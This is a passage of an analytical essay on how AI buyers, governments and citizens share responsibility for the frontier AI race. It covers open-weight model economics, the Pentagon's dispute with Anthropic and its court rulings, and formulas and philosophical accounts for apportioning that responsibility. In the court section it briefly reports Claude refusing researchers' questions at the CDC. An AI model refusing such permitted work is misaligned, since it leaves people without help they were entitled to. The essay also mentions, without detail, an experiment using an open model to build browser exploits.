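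The price gap varies just as much. Jerry Tang, who runs the hosting start-up Atlas Cloud, told The Indian Express that some Chinese open models are 80–90% as powerful as the leading closed ones for as little as 20% of the price. He sells access to such models, so his estimate may be generous. At the expensive end, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A company that runs a model itself also pays for engineers and machines that may stand idle at night.

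Tang thinks closed models remain best for demanding work such as coding and video generation, while open ones often excel at simple, specialised tasks. According to Key4biz, Tinder's technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, told the Financial Times that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were already intelligent enough for 90% of the dating app's needs. A six-month lag could therefore matter a great deal to the bank's security team, which faces attackers with the latest tools, but hardly at all to its marketing department.

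### How much money has moved

Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that sends companies' requests to different models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to Key4biz. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open-weight models.

Spending has shifted to open-weight models much less than usage has. In June, open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but received under 4% of the spending, according to its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Closed models therefore cost at least ten times as much per token, on average. In July, total spending on the gateway grew 37% and Anthropic's share of it rose from 61% to 65%. Anthropic's income from the gateway therefore rose by about 46% in the same month that DeepSeek became the gateway's second-largest developer by tokens. Customers seem to have added open models for cheap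 work more than they used them to replace Claude.

Kharazian, in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, reports that only 6.4% of the businesses on Ramp that pay for AI use platforms offering open models. He thinks the true share of open-model users is lower, since these platforms also sell closed models. But his measure misses firms that run models on their own machines or rent them from a large cloud. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), PwC's chief AI engineer, Scott Likens, said in August that clients were experimenting with open models but not yet using them at scale.

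### Whether open weights add other dangers

The main safety objection to open-weight models is that developers can't control them after release. Amodei wrote in a July statement for Anthropic that such models may carry a higher risk because it is very hard to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights. If someone uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital, no one can cut off their access, as the developer of a closed model could.

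Researchers at Epoch AI recently showed how attackers could use an open model. They used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six of its releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's makers hadn't yet sent the fixes to users.

Both sides of this debate have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to gain if governments scrutinize open models more closely. Within a week, OpenAI had also signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models, as had Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)). Nvidia has a financial interest in open models because it sells the chips that run them.

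But the objection applies more to releasing a model than to using one. Amodei himself opposes banning American businesses from using open models, because the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. A bank that downloads a model gives thieves nothing they couldn't already get. The bank may still encourage the developer to release a more dangerous model next, especially if it pays the developer or advertises its choice. It also has to monitor its own agents, since no developer does.

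Open models may also speed up the race. Rivals can study a published model and build on it, and a follower only a few months behind gives the leaders a reason to hurry. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have lately released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the previous period. The two companies were also competing with each other, so open models can't be the only cause.

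People who favour open models reply that cheap alternatives make it less profitable to lead. Suppose a new model costs $5 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until an open model matches it. The developer makes $3 billion if its lead lasts eight months but loses $1 billion if it lasts four. It might respond to a shorter lead by training fewer large models, releasing them sooner, or accepting the loss in the hope of automating AI research before its rivals do.

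So far, cheaper AI hasn't ended the reward for leading the race. Morningstar estimates that the price of a given amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, according to TechCentral.ie. But a Morningstar analyst told the site that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending while use keeps growing at its current pace. That growth may not last, though. In September, DSHR's Blog (2026) listed cheap open models among three major threats to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public. A buyer who chooses an open model can be fairly confident of paying frontier developers less, but has little evidence that this will slow them down.

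| Option | Who receives the money | Capability lost | Risk added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model on the buyer's own machines | Chipmaker, power company and staff | About 4 months overall; 6–7 in cybersecurity | No outside monitoring; some encouragement for further releases |
| Open model from an independent host | Host and its suppliers; sometimes the developer | Same | Similar, though the host can cut off misuse |
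| Open model on a large cloud | Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Same | Similar, and the payment helps a company that builds or funds frontier AI |
| Open model from its developer's paid service | The developer | Same | Funds a developer in the race and its future open releases |
| Older model from the same developer | The same developer | Depends on the model's age | Little, but the developer may withdraw it |
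| Cheaper model from the same developer | The same developer, usually much less | About 3–7 points on Epoch AI's index in two examples | Little, unless low prices lead to much heavier use |
| Specialised model from outside the race | Its maker and any host | Little on its own task, a lot on others | Little, unless the maker joins the race |

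## Government contracts and the citizen's share of responsibility

A company that doesn't want to pay frontier developers can run an open model on its own machines. Its staff may still help pay those developers through their taxes, because governments buy frontier AI too.

A government that dislikes how a developer tests its models can ask for better terms or leave, as any customer can, but it can also pass a law that binds every developer. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) describes the American government as at once the largest buyer, the rule writer and the gatekeeper to federal business.

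Other buyers also treat a government's choice as a sign of approval. American law requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers had to document that their products met the standard. According to Tillipman, companies and other public bodies then began demanding the same documents. A government that bought only from developers with audited safety practices might have a similar influence.

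Governments also buy AI with taxes, which people have to pay even if they object to the contracts, whereas a shareholder who objects to her company's AI contracts can sell her shares.

### How much the American government pays

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling that summer. If the Pentagon spent the full amount, Anthropic would get $100 million a year, equal to about 2% of its 2025 revenue but only 0.3% of its revenue in the year to September 2026.

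Civilian agencies paid almost nothing at first. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the federal government their models for $1, and Google and xAI then offered theirs for 47 and 42 cents. Such offers get staff used to a product and make it harder to give up later. OpenAI's newer federal deal is at half price.

Much more revenue depends on the government indirectly, because defence contractors and other federal suppliers use frontier models in their own work. Anthropic told a court that losing this business could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The estimate helped Anthropic's case, but the government didn't rebut it. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the maximum annual revenue from the Pentagon's award.

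### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model or block a banned use.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, one on weapons and one on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing laws didn't anticipate.

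In a memo of 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Tillipman, *Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026). He was discussing how quickly the military should adopt AI, not how quickly developers should train it, but any developer that wanted Pentagon business could see that the department worried more about moving too slowly than about imperfect alignment.

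Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. He was thus threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

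Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that needed time up to six months. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He issued the formal designation on 3 March under two laws.

OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The contract allowed any lawful use and set limits on surveillance and weapons by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. After protests by AI companies' employees and a consumer boycott, Altman announced an amendment on 2 March stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

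Tillipman doubts that the new wording would stop much. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and it compiled files on 500 Americans, the Pentagon could say it never intended to watch them. The Pentagon also first decides what the law allows, whereas Anthropic had wanted explicit bans. OpenAI says it keeps control of technical safeguards that can block forbidden uses, and Tillipman thinks these may protect people better than the contract does. But Hegseth's memo also told officials to use models free from any such constraints that might limit lawful military work.

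### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first.

Lin relied partly on the Pentagon's behaviour. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, his undersecretary wrote to Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". By the summer, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she held that the measures against Anthropic were an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power", and that Hegseth had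 no authority to make contractors boycott it.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached a different result on 25 September, voting two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covers risks from "any person". The majority therefore didn't require hostile intent. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what the company said in public.

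According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority pointed to an earlier case in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, according to Lin's ruling, the refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

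On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

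For now, one designation is permanently blocked and the other is in force. The Pentagon can still require contractors to remove Claude from their work for it. It is less clear whether contractors may use Claude for their own administration, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the answer to vary from case to case (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

### A customer against its supplier's limits

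The Pentagon used its spending to remove limits that a developer had set for safety reasons, while buyers who want a safer race often hope to use theirs to make developers more careful.

The best argument for the Pentagon is that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use their equipment. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a tool the military relies on. That objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do, but not a reason to make a defence contractor stop using Claude for unrelated work.

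The measures alarmed customers even though Lin soon blocked them. More than a hundred companies told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. Anthropic's revenue kept rising quickly, but that doesn't prove a developer can safely defy the government, because the injunction held off most of the damage.

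The two limits concerned how the military used Claude, so keeping them wouldn't have slowed the race. But the appeals court's reasoning could also affect limits that would slow it. If a developer withheld a new model from the Pentagon because it had failed a safety test, officials might call that refusal a supply-chain risk too. Other developers have now seen that a refusal can lead to this label.

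### Rules for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies nearly adopted the Pentagon's approach. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, published a draft clause for AI contracts. The clause would have given the government a licence to use a system for any lawful government purpose and overridden the vendor's terms. It would also have barred systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

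Technology companies objected to the draft's breadth, including its ban on foreign components. GSA published a revised version on 17 June that dropped both the licence and the ban. It issued the current text on 28 September without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and the clause took effect on 19 October.

The current clause covers contracts in which a language model is a material part of the purchase and directly handles government data. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* lists vendors' main duties. Vendors must give agencies a way to oversee and interrupt the model, and must report within 72 hours any security incident that may affect government data. They may not train models on that data unless the contract allows it, and they must disclose whether they have altered a model at a foreign government's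 request.

Most of these duties protect the government the way standard business contracts protect companies. None of them concerns how a developer controls the models it is still training.

GSA could still add stronger conditions to the clause. Companies that build another developer's model into a product for the government are responsible for meeting the requirements even if they don't control the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). They therefore have a reason to demand information from the developer. If GSA required contractors to supply an outside safety audit, hundreds of them might soon be asking for the same report.

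### What a contract can regulate

In March 2026, Tillipman argued that contracts are a poor way to govern military AI. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and officials negotiate it without the public debate that precedes a law. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote an important term in their contract within days, and the public learned of it from Altman's social media post.

Enforcement also comes too late. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. Many AI deals appear to fall outside even those rules. If the Pentagon used a model for forbidden surveillance, the developer might win compensation two years later, but the people under surveillance would get nothing. Ending the contract would stop later misuse but couldn't undo what had already happened. Tillipman concludes that Congress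 and the courts should settle these questions.

Her second argument, from June, is that governments can control suppliers very effectively through procurement. A new executive order had invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before other trusted partners received them. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, but an agency can still prefer suppliers that take part. Suppose it scores bids out of 100 and awards five points for participation. A developer that stays out and loses a contract by three points will probably take part next time without being ordered to.

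Such preferences often become requirements. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, began as guidance to agencies. It soon became a practical condition of selling to them, and Congress later wrote it into law. Main contractors may also pass federal requirements on to their suppliers, so a developer may have to meet them without signing a government contract.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different parties. The government can seriously harm a supplier, which has little recourse if the government breaks a contract. A requirement for testing before release would also delay every federal supplier by a similar amount, so accepting it would not put any of them behind the others.

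The order's tests have two weaknesses as a check on the race. They focus on models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which is only one route to catastrophe, and the standard for deciding which models need special handling is secret. Tillipman would keep the test questions confidential, since publishing them would help developers cheat, but have a civilian office publish the standard so that courts, Congress and competitors could judge whether officials had applied it fairly.

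Canada attaches public conditions to some of the AI its government uses. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that help federal officials make decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit. Departments must assess a system's likely impact before using it and publish the result. If they buy a commercial system, they must keep the right to examine and test it, and for decisions with the greatest impact, a person must make the final choice. These conditions protect applicants from bad decisions and don't cover how a developer trains its systems, but they show that a government can make access for testing a normal term of purchase.

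### What citizens owe for what their state buys

A citizen can have a duty to help put right the harm her government causes without being to blame for it. If a child breaks a neighbour's window, the parents may have to replace the glass even if they did nothing wrong. Blame depends on what a person did and knew, but this duty can come from her relationship to whoever caused the harm. Philosophers disagree about whether citizenship can create such a duty.

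In *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2011), Anna Stilz argues that citizens share responsibility for what their state does, provided it is a democracy that protects people's basic rights. Citizens need such a state to define and enforce those rights, so they have good reason to accept it as acting for them. A citizen can't rely on its courts and police and then disclaim responsibility for its decisions whenever she voted for the losing side. By this argument, someone who opposed the Pentagon's contracts isn't to blame for them, but she shares the duty to repair any harm they cause. People living under a dictatorship don't have this duty, because their state doesn't act for them in the same sense.

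One objection is that people can want a state's protection without approving of everything it buys. Stilz can reply that she isn't claiming dissenters approved. Any state that makes decisions for millions of people will sometimes make bad ones, and someone has to pay for them. If only supporters paid, people could avoid paying by keeping quiet about how they voted.

In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), Avia Pasternak bases the duty on citizens' willing participation in their state. Many people willingly vote, obey the law and pay taxes, and they think of themselves as members. She argues that they should accept a share of the costs when their state does wrong, even if they disagreed with the policy. People can pay taxes willingly even though the law forces them to, just as a guest who is enjoying a party stays willingly even if someone has locked the door. Her argument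 doesn't cover people who truly reject their membership and take part only because they have no choice.

Eric Beerbohm argues in *In Our Name* (2012) that democratic citizens can be complicit in their government's wrongs, because they help choose the lawmakers, whose laws bind other people in their name. Complicity involves some fault, so on his view citizens have a stronger duty to take part in politics when their government may be doing wrong. Not voting doesn't clear them of complicity. They don't need to become experts in AI contracts, because they can supply the moral principles and leave lawmakers to apply them.

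Much of this debate is about paying for harm that has already happened, such as reparations after an unjust war, so these accounts need some adjustment for the AI race. If an AI catastrophe killed most people, there would be little left to repair and few people to pay. The duty would have to be mainly to prevent the harm, which is close to Young's view that people who contribute to an unjust system share responsibility for changing it.

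A voter deserves the most blame if she backed a candidate because he promised to remove developers' safety limits. It would be harsh to blame her if she chose him for his tax policy and had never heard of the dispute, though all three accounts could still give her a duty to respond once she learns of it. A dissenter who has objected publicly has already done part of what Beerbohm asks, but for Stilz and Pasternak she normally still has to share the costs.

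The amount of tax a citizen pays toward these contracts is a poor guide to her responsibility for them. If the Pentagon spent all four $200 million awards over two years, they would cost $400 million a year, or about $2.50 for each of roughly 160 million income-tax returns. Someone with a $20-a-month chatbot subscription pays a developer almost a hundred times as much. Withholding the $2.50 would be pointless as well as illegal, since the government would collect it with a penalty and pay the developers anyway. A foreign resident also pays taxes but usually can't vote, so she has much less say over how the government spends the money.

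A citizen's political influence matters more than her taxes, because only the state can make rules that bind every company. If citizens never ask for such rules, they leave in place the competitive pressure that companies use as their excuse.

Unlike most public bodies, a defence ministry can also cite competition as a reason for its decisions, because other countries' armies will use AI. This may justify buying models to defend against an attack, but it doesn't justify forcing a supplier to drop limits on surveillance of the country's own people.

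Citizens can try to influence the contracts even without special access to officials. GSA plans to put its AI clause through formal rulemaking, which includes a public comment period. Companies' objections have already helped change the clause twice in 2026, mostly in suppliers' favor. A citizen could propose that the government buy only from developers that accept an outside audit of their unreleased models, and ask her representatives to support that condition.

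## Dividing responsibility according to spending

Unlike taxpayers, companies choose what they spend on AI, and their bills range from a few hundred dollars to $2 billion a year. It seems natural to hold the biggest spenders most responsible for the race, and a simple formula would do that:

> Buyer's share = (buyer's spending ÷ developer's revenue) × customer-funded part × developer's part in the total risk

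The customer-funded share is the fraction of the developer's spending that customers pay for, and investors cover the rest. The developer's share of the total risk is the fraction of the race's risk that comes from this developer.

A buyer knows what it spends, and a listed developer publishes its revenue. The share funded by customers can be roughly measured, but it depends on the period. For Anthropic, it was about two-thirds from 2023 to mid-2026, but 96% in the first half of 2026 alone. Nobody can measure the developer's share of the total risk, so the 25% in this table is invented. The developer in the table has yearly revenue of $35 billion, about what Anthropic took in during the year to September 2026.

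| | Firm paying $10 million a year | Average top-five customer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | 0.029% | 5% |
| After multiplying by the customer-funded part (96%) | 0.027% | 4.8% |
| After multiplying by the developer's part in the risk (25%) | 0.007%, or 1 in 14,600 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |

If the developer's part were 10%, the smaller firm's share would be 0.003%. At 40% it would be 0.011%.

The formula assigns no responsibility to the developer. If customers fund 96% of its spending and investors fund the rest, these two groups bear all the responsibility for its part in the risk, and the executives who decide what to build bear none. The formula therefore can't be a correct account of blame. It makes more sense as a way for a developer's funders to divide their responsibility among themselves, in addition to the developer's own.

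### Counting resold access

Shares of responsibility add up properly only if each dollar is counted once. Suppose the maker of a coding tool pays Anthropic $300 million a year for access to Claude and sells the tool to 5,000 clients for $100,000 each. If the toolmaker counts its $300 million and the clients count the $500 million they paid, their total is $800 million, although Anthropic received only $300 million.

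The clients could instead count only the $60,000 each that reached Anthropic, but then the toolmaker would have to count nothing. The toolmaker would also have to tell its clients the figure, which it may consider a trade secret. Assigning the whole $300 million to the toolmaker is simpler and probably fairer, since the toolmaker chooses the model. If its share cost it anything, it could raise its prices to cover that. The same problem affects the 5% in the table if any top-five customer resells access.

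Cloud marketplaces cause a different error. If a firm buys $10 million of Claude through Google's marketplace and counts it all towards Anthropic, it overstates its support for Anthropic and omits the about $3.3 million kept by Google, which is also a developer.

Developers' accounting also distorts shares of responsibility based on spending. When a customer pays $10 million for OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure, OpenAI records only about $2 million as revenue. Dividing that $2 million by OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026 gives the customer a share of 0.006%. A customer that bought the same amount directly from OpenAI would have a share of 0.029%, even though both use the same models equally.

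The choice of accounting method matters less for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company's finances who said that switching to net accounting would reduce its revenue by 6–10%. The partner fees in the later filing suggest a reduction of about 17%. Even then, a firm that pays Anthropic $10 million directly would account for only 0.034% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 0.029%.

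### Why a tonne is easier to divide than a risk

Banks already use a similar formula for greenhouse gases. More than 670 financial institutions have joined the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF), which publishes the rules. Under PCAF's *The Global GHG Accounting and Reporting Standard Part A* (2025), a bank divides what it has lent to or invested in a company by the company's total value. It multiplies the result, called the attribution factor, by the company's yearly emissions. For example, if a bank holds $50 million in shares and bonds of a company worth $1 billion, its attribution factor is 5%. If the company emits 200,000 tonnes in a year, the bank reports 10,000 tonnes.

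PCAF chose its denominator so that the portions of a company's emissions attributed to shareholders and lenders add up to 100%. For a listed company, it uses roughly the market value of the shares plus the debt, and it doesn't subtract cash. In PCAF's example, a company has 50 of equity, 50 of debt and 20 of cash. Subtracting the cash would leave a value of 80, so shareholders and lenders would each report 62.5% of the emissions, or 125% in total.

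PCAF's rule divides emissions among investors and lenders, whereas the spending formula mainly concerns customers. Using both for AI without the customer-funded part would count nearly everything twice. Amazon, for example, could receive one share of responsibility as an owner, another as a customer and a third for what it resells. Anthropic's prospectus describes the big cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and Amazon owns about 9% of Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

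Some double counting remains even for emissions. A power station's emissions are also part of the footprint of the factory that buys its electricity, so a bank that lends to both companies counts them twice. PCAF accepts that banks can't avoid this and has them report direct and supply-chain emissions separately. AI buyers could likewise report their direct payments to a developer separately from what they pay it through other products.

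More fundamentally, companies' emissions can be measured and added together, and a tonne from one chimney warms the planet about as much as a tonne from another. The danger of the race is harder to divide because it comes partly from how developers react to each other. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 2% if either of two developers worked alone, but is 10% when they race. One developer could say it is responsible for 2 of the 10 percentage points, the risk it would create alone. A critic could say 8, because the risk would fall by that much if the developer stopped. Splitting the total equally gives 5. The developer's share of the risk could therefore be 20%, 50% or 80%, even though everyone agrees on the facts.

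A buyer's share of a developer's revenue can also fall just because other customers spend more. A firm that paid Anthropic $10 million in 2025 supplied 0.22% of the company's revenue. If it paid the same in the year to September 2026, it supplied 0.03%. The firm had done nothing to reduce its responsibility, and Anthropic was building more powerful models.

### Parfit's rescue missions

Even if the figures were perfect, a buyer's share wouldn't be a good guide to whether to buy. The philosopher Derek Parfit explains why in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines 100 miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save them. Five are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people elsewhere by herself. If all five save the miners, her equal share is 20 lives, which is more than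 ten, so by that count she should stay. But the other four can save the miners without her, so if she stays, ten people die needlessly.

In a second case, only four people are available, and it takes all four to save the 100. One of them could leave and save 50 other people alone. Her share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, so by that count she should leave. But if she does, she saves 50 people and the 100 die.

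Parfit concludes that people should compare what would happen if they acted with what would happen if they didn't. By that test, when it takes four rescuers to save 100 people, each rescuer saves 100 lives, with the help of the others.

An AI buyer that judged its responsibility by its share of a developer's revenue could make both mistakes. It might give up a useful tool to get rid of its share, even though a waiting customer would immediately take its place. Or it might decline to sign a pledge because it supplies only 1% of the revenue, even though its signature would bring the pledge into force for customers that supply 10%.

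Under Parfit's test, several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome, rather than each holding a share of the responsibility. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate that a speaker wins by two judges' votes to one. The speaker and the two judges who voted for them each made the difference, so each is responsible for the whole victory. In the same way, a developer, its investors and its largest customers could each be fully responsible for a model that none of them could have paid for or built alone. A customer can't reduce its responsibility by pointing out how many others are also responsible.

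Comparing outcomes can also miss wrongdoing when no single person's act makes a difference. In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changed the outcome, but both plainly acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. To exclude bystanders, he limits the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

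There may be no single smallest group of AI buyers. If a developer would cut its plans after losing $5 billion a year, three average top-five customers could cause the cut by leaving, and so could about 2,300 average large customers. Parfit's example of five rescuers on a platform that needs only four raises the same difficulty, and he admits that his account needs a further claim to deal with it.

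Critics also doubt that Parfit's two answers fit together. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Ben Eggleston argues that the point about sets of acts commits Parfit to the view that mere participation matters. That would give the unneeded fifth rescuer some reason to stay on the platform, which Parfit wanted to deny. A buyer that thinks taking part in the race is wrong whatever the effect faces a version of this problem, because it has to say how much participation counts when leaving helps nobody.

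### Shapley values

A method named after the economist Lloyd Shapley takes account of who was needed and still produces shares that add up to the total. Each party's share is the average of what it would add on joining the project, taken over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time.

Suppose a developer can build a model that adds 12 percentage points of risk if customer A or customer B pays for it. Either one's money would be enough. There are six possible orders:

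| Order of joining | Who makes the model possible |
|---|---|
| Developer, A, B | A |
| Developer, B, A | B |
| A, developer, B | Developer |
| B, developer, A | Developer |
| A, B, developer | Developer |
| B, A, developer | Developer |

The developer makes the model possible in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 8 points. Each customer does so in one order and gets 2. If A and B split the bill, the spending formula would give them 6 points each and the developer none. Comparing the outcome with and without each customer would give each of them zero, since the other could have paid. The Shapley values seem closest to common sense here, because they assign most of the responsibility to the developer and some to each customer.

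If the model needs both customers' money, each of the three parties is the last one needed in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 4 of the 12 points. But any of them could prevent all 12 by refusing, so a buyer's Shapley value can be far smaller than the amount it could prevent.

Choosing between actions by their Shapley values repeats the mistake that Parfit found. The values credit each of the five rescuers with 20 lives and each of the four with 25, the same numbers that led to the wrong decisions. Calculating them also requires an estimate of the risk for every possible combination of parties. Three parties have eight combinations, but for Anthropic's 11,900 large customers the number of combinations has more than 3,500 digits. A computer could sample some of these combinations, but nobody knows the risk for any of them.

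### Benefit, power and knowledge

Two firms that each spend $10 million on AI may differ in ways that matter more than their spending. One may save $50 million by using AI while the other breaks even, and if responsibility depends on benefit, the first has much more of it. A bank that helps design a developer's safeguards has more power to change the developer's conduct than a retailer that spends the same amount, so Young would give the bank more responsibility. A board that has read the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus has less excuse than one whose staff use Claude inside another company's software without knowing it.

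Combining knowledge, power and spending into one score is unnecessary and would require weights that nobody could defend. Knowledge matters most for assigning blame, and power matters most for deciding who should act first. Spending is most useful for dividing a cost, because a firm's AI bill is easy to check and roughly indicates what it can afford.

### What a share would oblige a buyer to do

For the reasons Parfit gives, a firm can't decide whether to stop buying by looking at its 0.007% share. Spending shares are more useful for splitting the cost of something buyers do together. If Anthropic's customers ran a $20 million campaign for binding safety rules and split the bill in proportion to their spending, the firm that spends $10 million would owe about $5,700 and the average top-five customer $1 million. Few customers could then cite cost as a reason not to press for rules.

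Insurance would cost more. According to Sacra, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that liabilities from a catastrophe could exceed its insurance cover. Suppose an AI-run cyberattack did $50 billion of damage beyond what the developer and its insurers could pay, and customers had agreed to cover the rest in proportion to their shares of the developer's revenue. The firm that spends $10 million a year would owe $14.3 million. If the chance of such an attack were 1% a year, a fair premium would be $143,000, or 1.4% of the firm's yearly bill. An insurer would also have a reason to demand audits of the developer, but no insurance could compensate people for a catastrophe that killed everyone.

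Buyers could also pay for the risk itself. If the race caused $14 billion of expected harm to outsiders each year, each customer would owe about 10 cents for every dollar it spent, based on the figures in the first table. All of a developer's customers would owe the same rate, so nobody would need to calculate individual shares. A government could collect the money by taxing the developer's sales, which would also reach buyers who would never pay voluntarily.

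### Offsetting a subscription

Until there is such a tax, a buyer can donate to AI safety work. In a 2024 forum discussion of a ChatGPT boycott, one commenter claimed that donating less than $1 a month would offset a $20 subscription. When asked for the basis, the commenter said they would happily press a button that gave the Long-Term Future Fund $1 and OpenAI $20, but openly offered no justification for this belief. The estimate of $10 a year for the same subscription is similar, but two guesses by people on similar forums only weakly support each other.

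The claim is true only if a donated dollar lowers the risk more than 20 times as much as a dollar of revenue raises it. This could be true, because safety work receives far less money than AI development, so each extra dollar is a larger addition. Other forum users doubt it. One argued that a large foundation already pays for the best safety projects and that the field lacks people more than money, in which case a small donor's dollar would go to something less useful. A 5% donation would also offset less harm as more buyers made one, because the last dollars donated would surely do less good than the first. Donations of 5% on the $40 billion that organisations pay Anthropic and OpenAI would total $2 billion a year.

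Some people reject offsetting on principle. A forum user compared it to an animal-welfare campaigner eating factory-farmed meat and donating to animal charities. But the donation saves different animals from the ones the campaigner eats, which weakens the comparison. A catastrophe from AI would threaten everyone, so a donation that lowered the risk by as much as a purchase raised it would leave everyone as safe as before.

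At 5%, the $10 million firm would give $500,000 a year. That is an offset only if the firm wouldn't have donated the money anyway and the recipient is independent of the developer. The firm should also set the donation as a percentage of its bill. Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier, so a typical firm that had committed then to a dollar amount equal to 5% of its bill would now be giving less than 0.6%.
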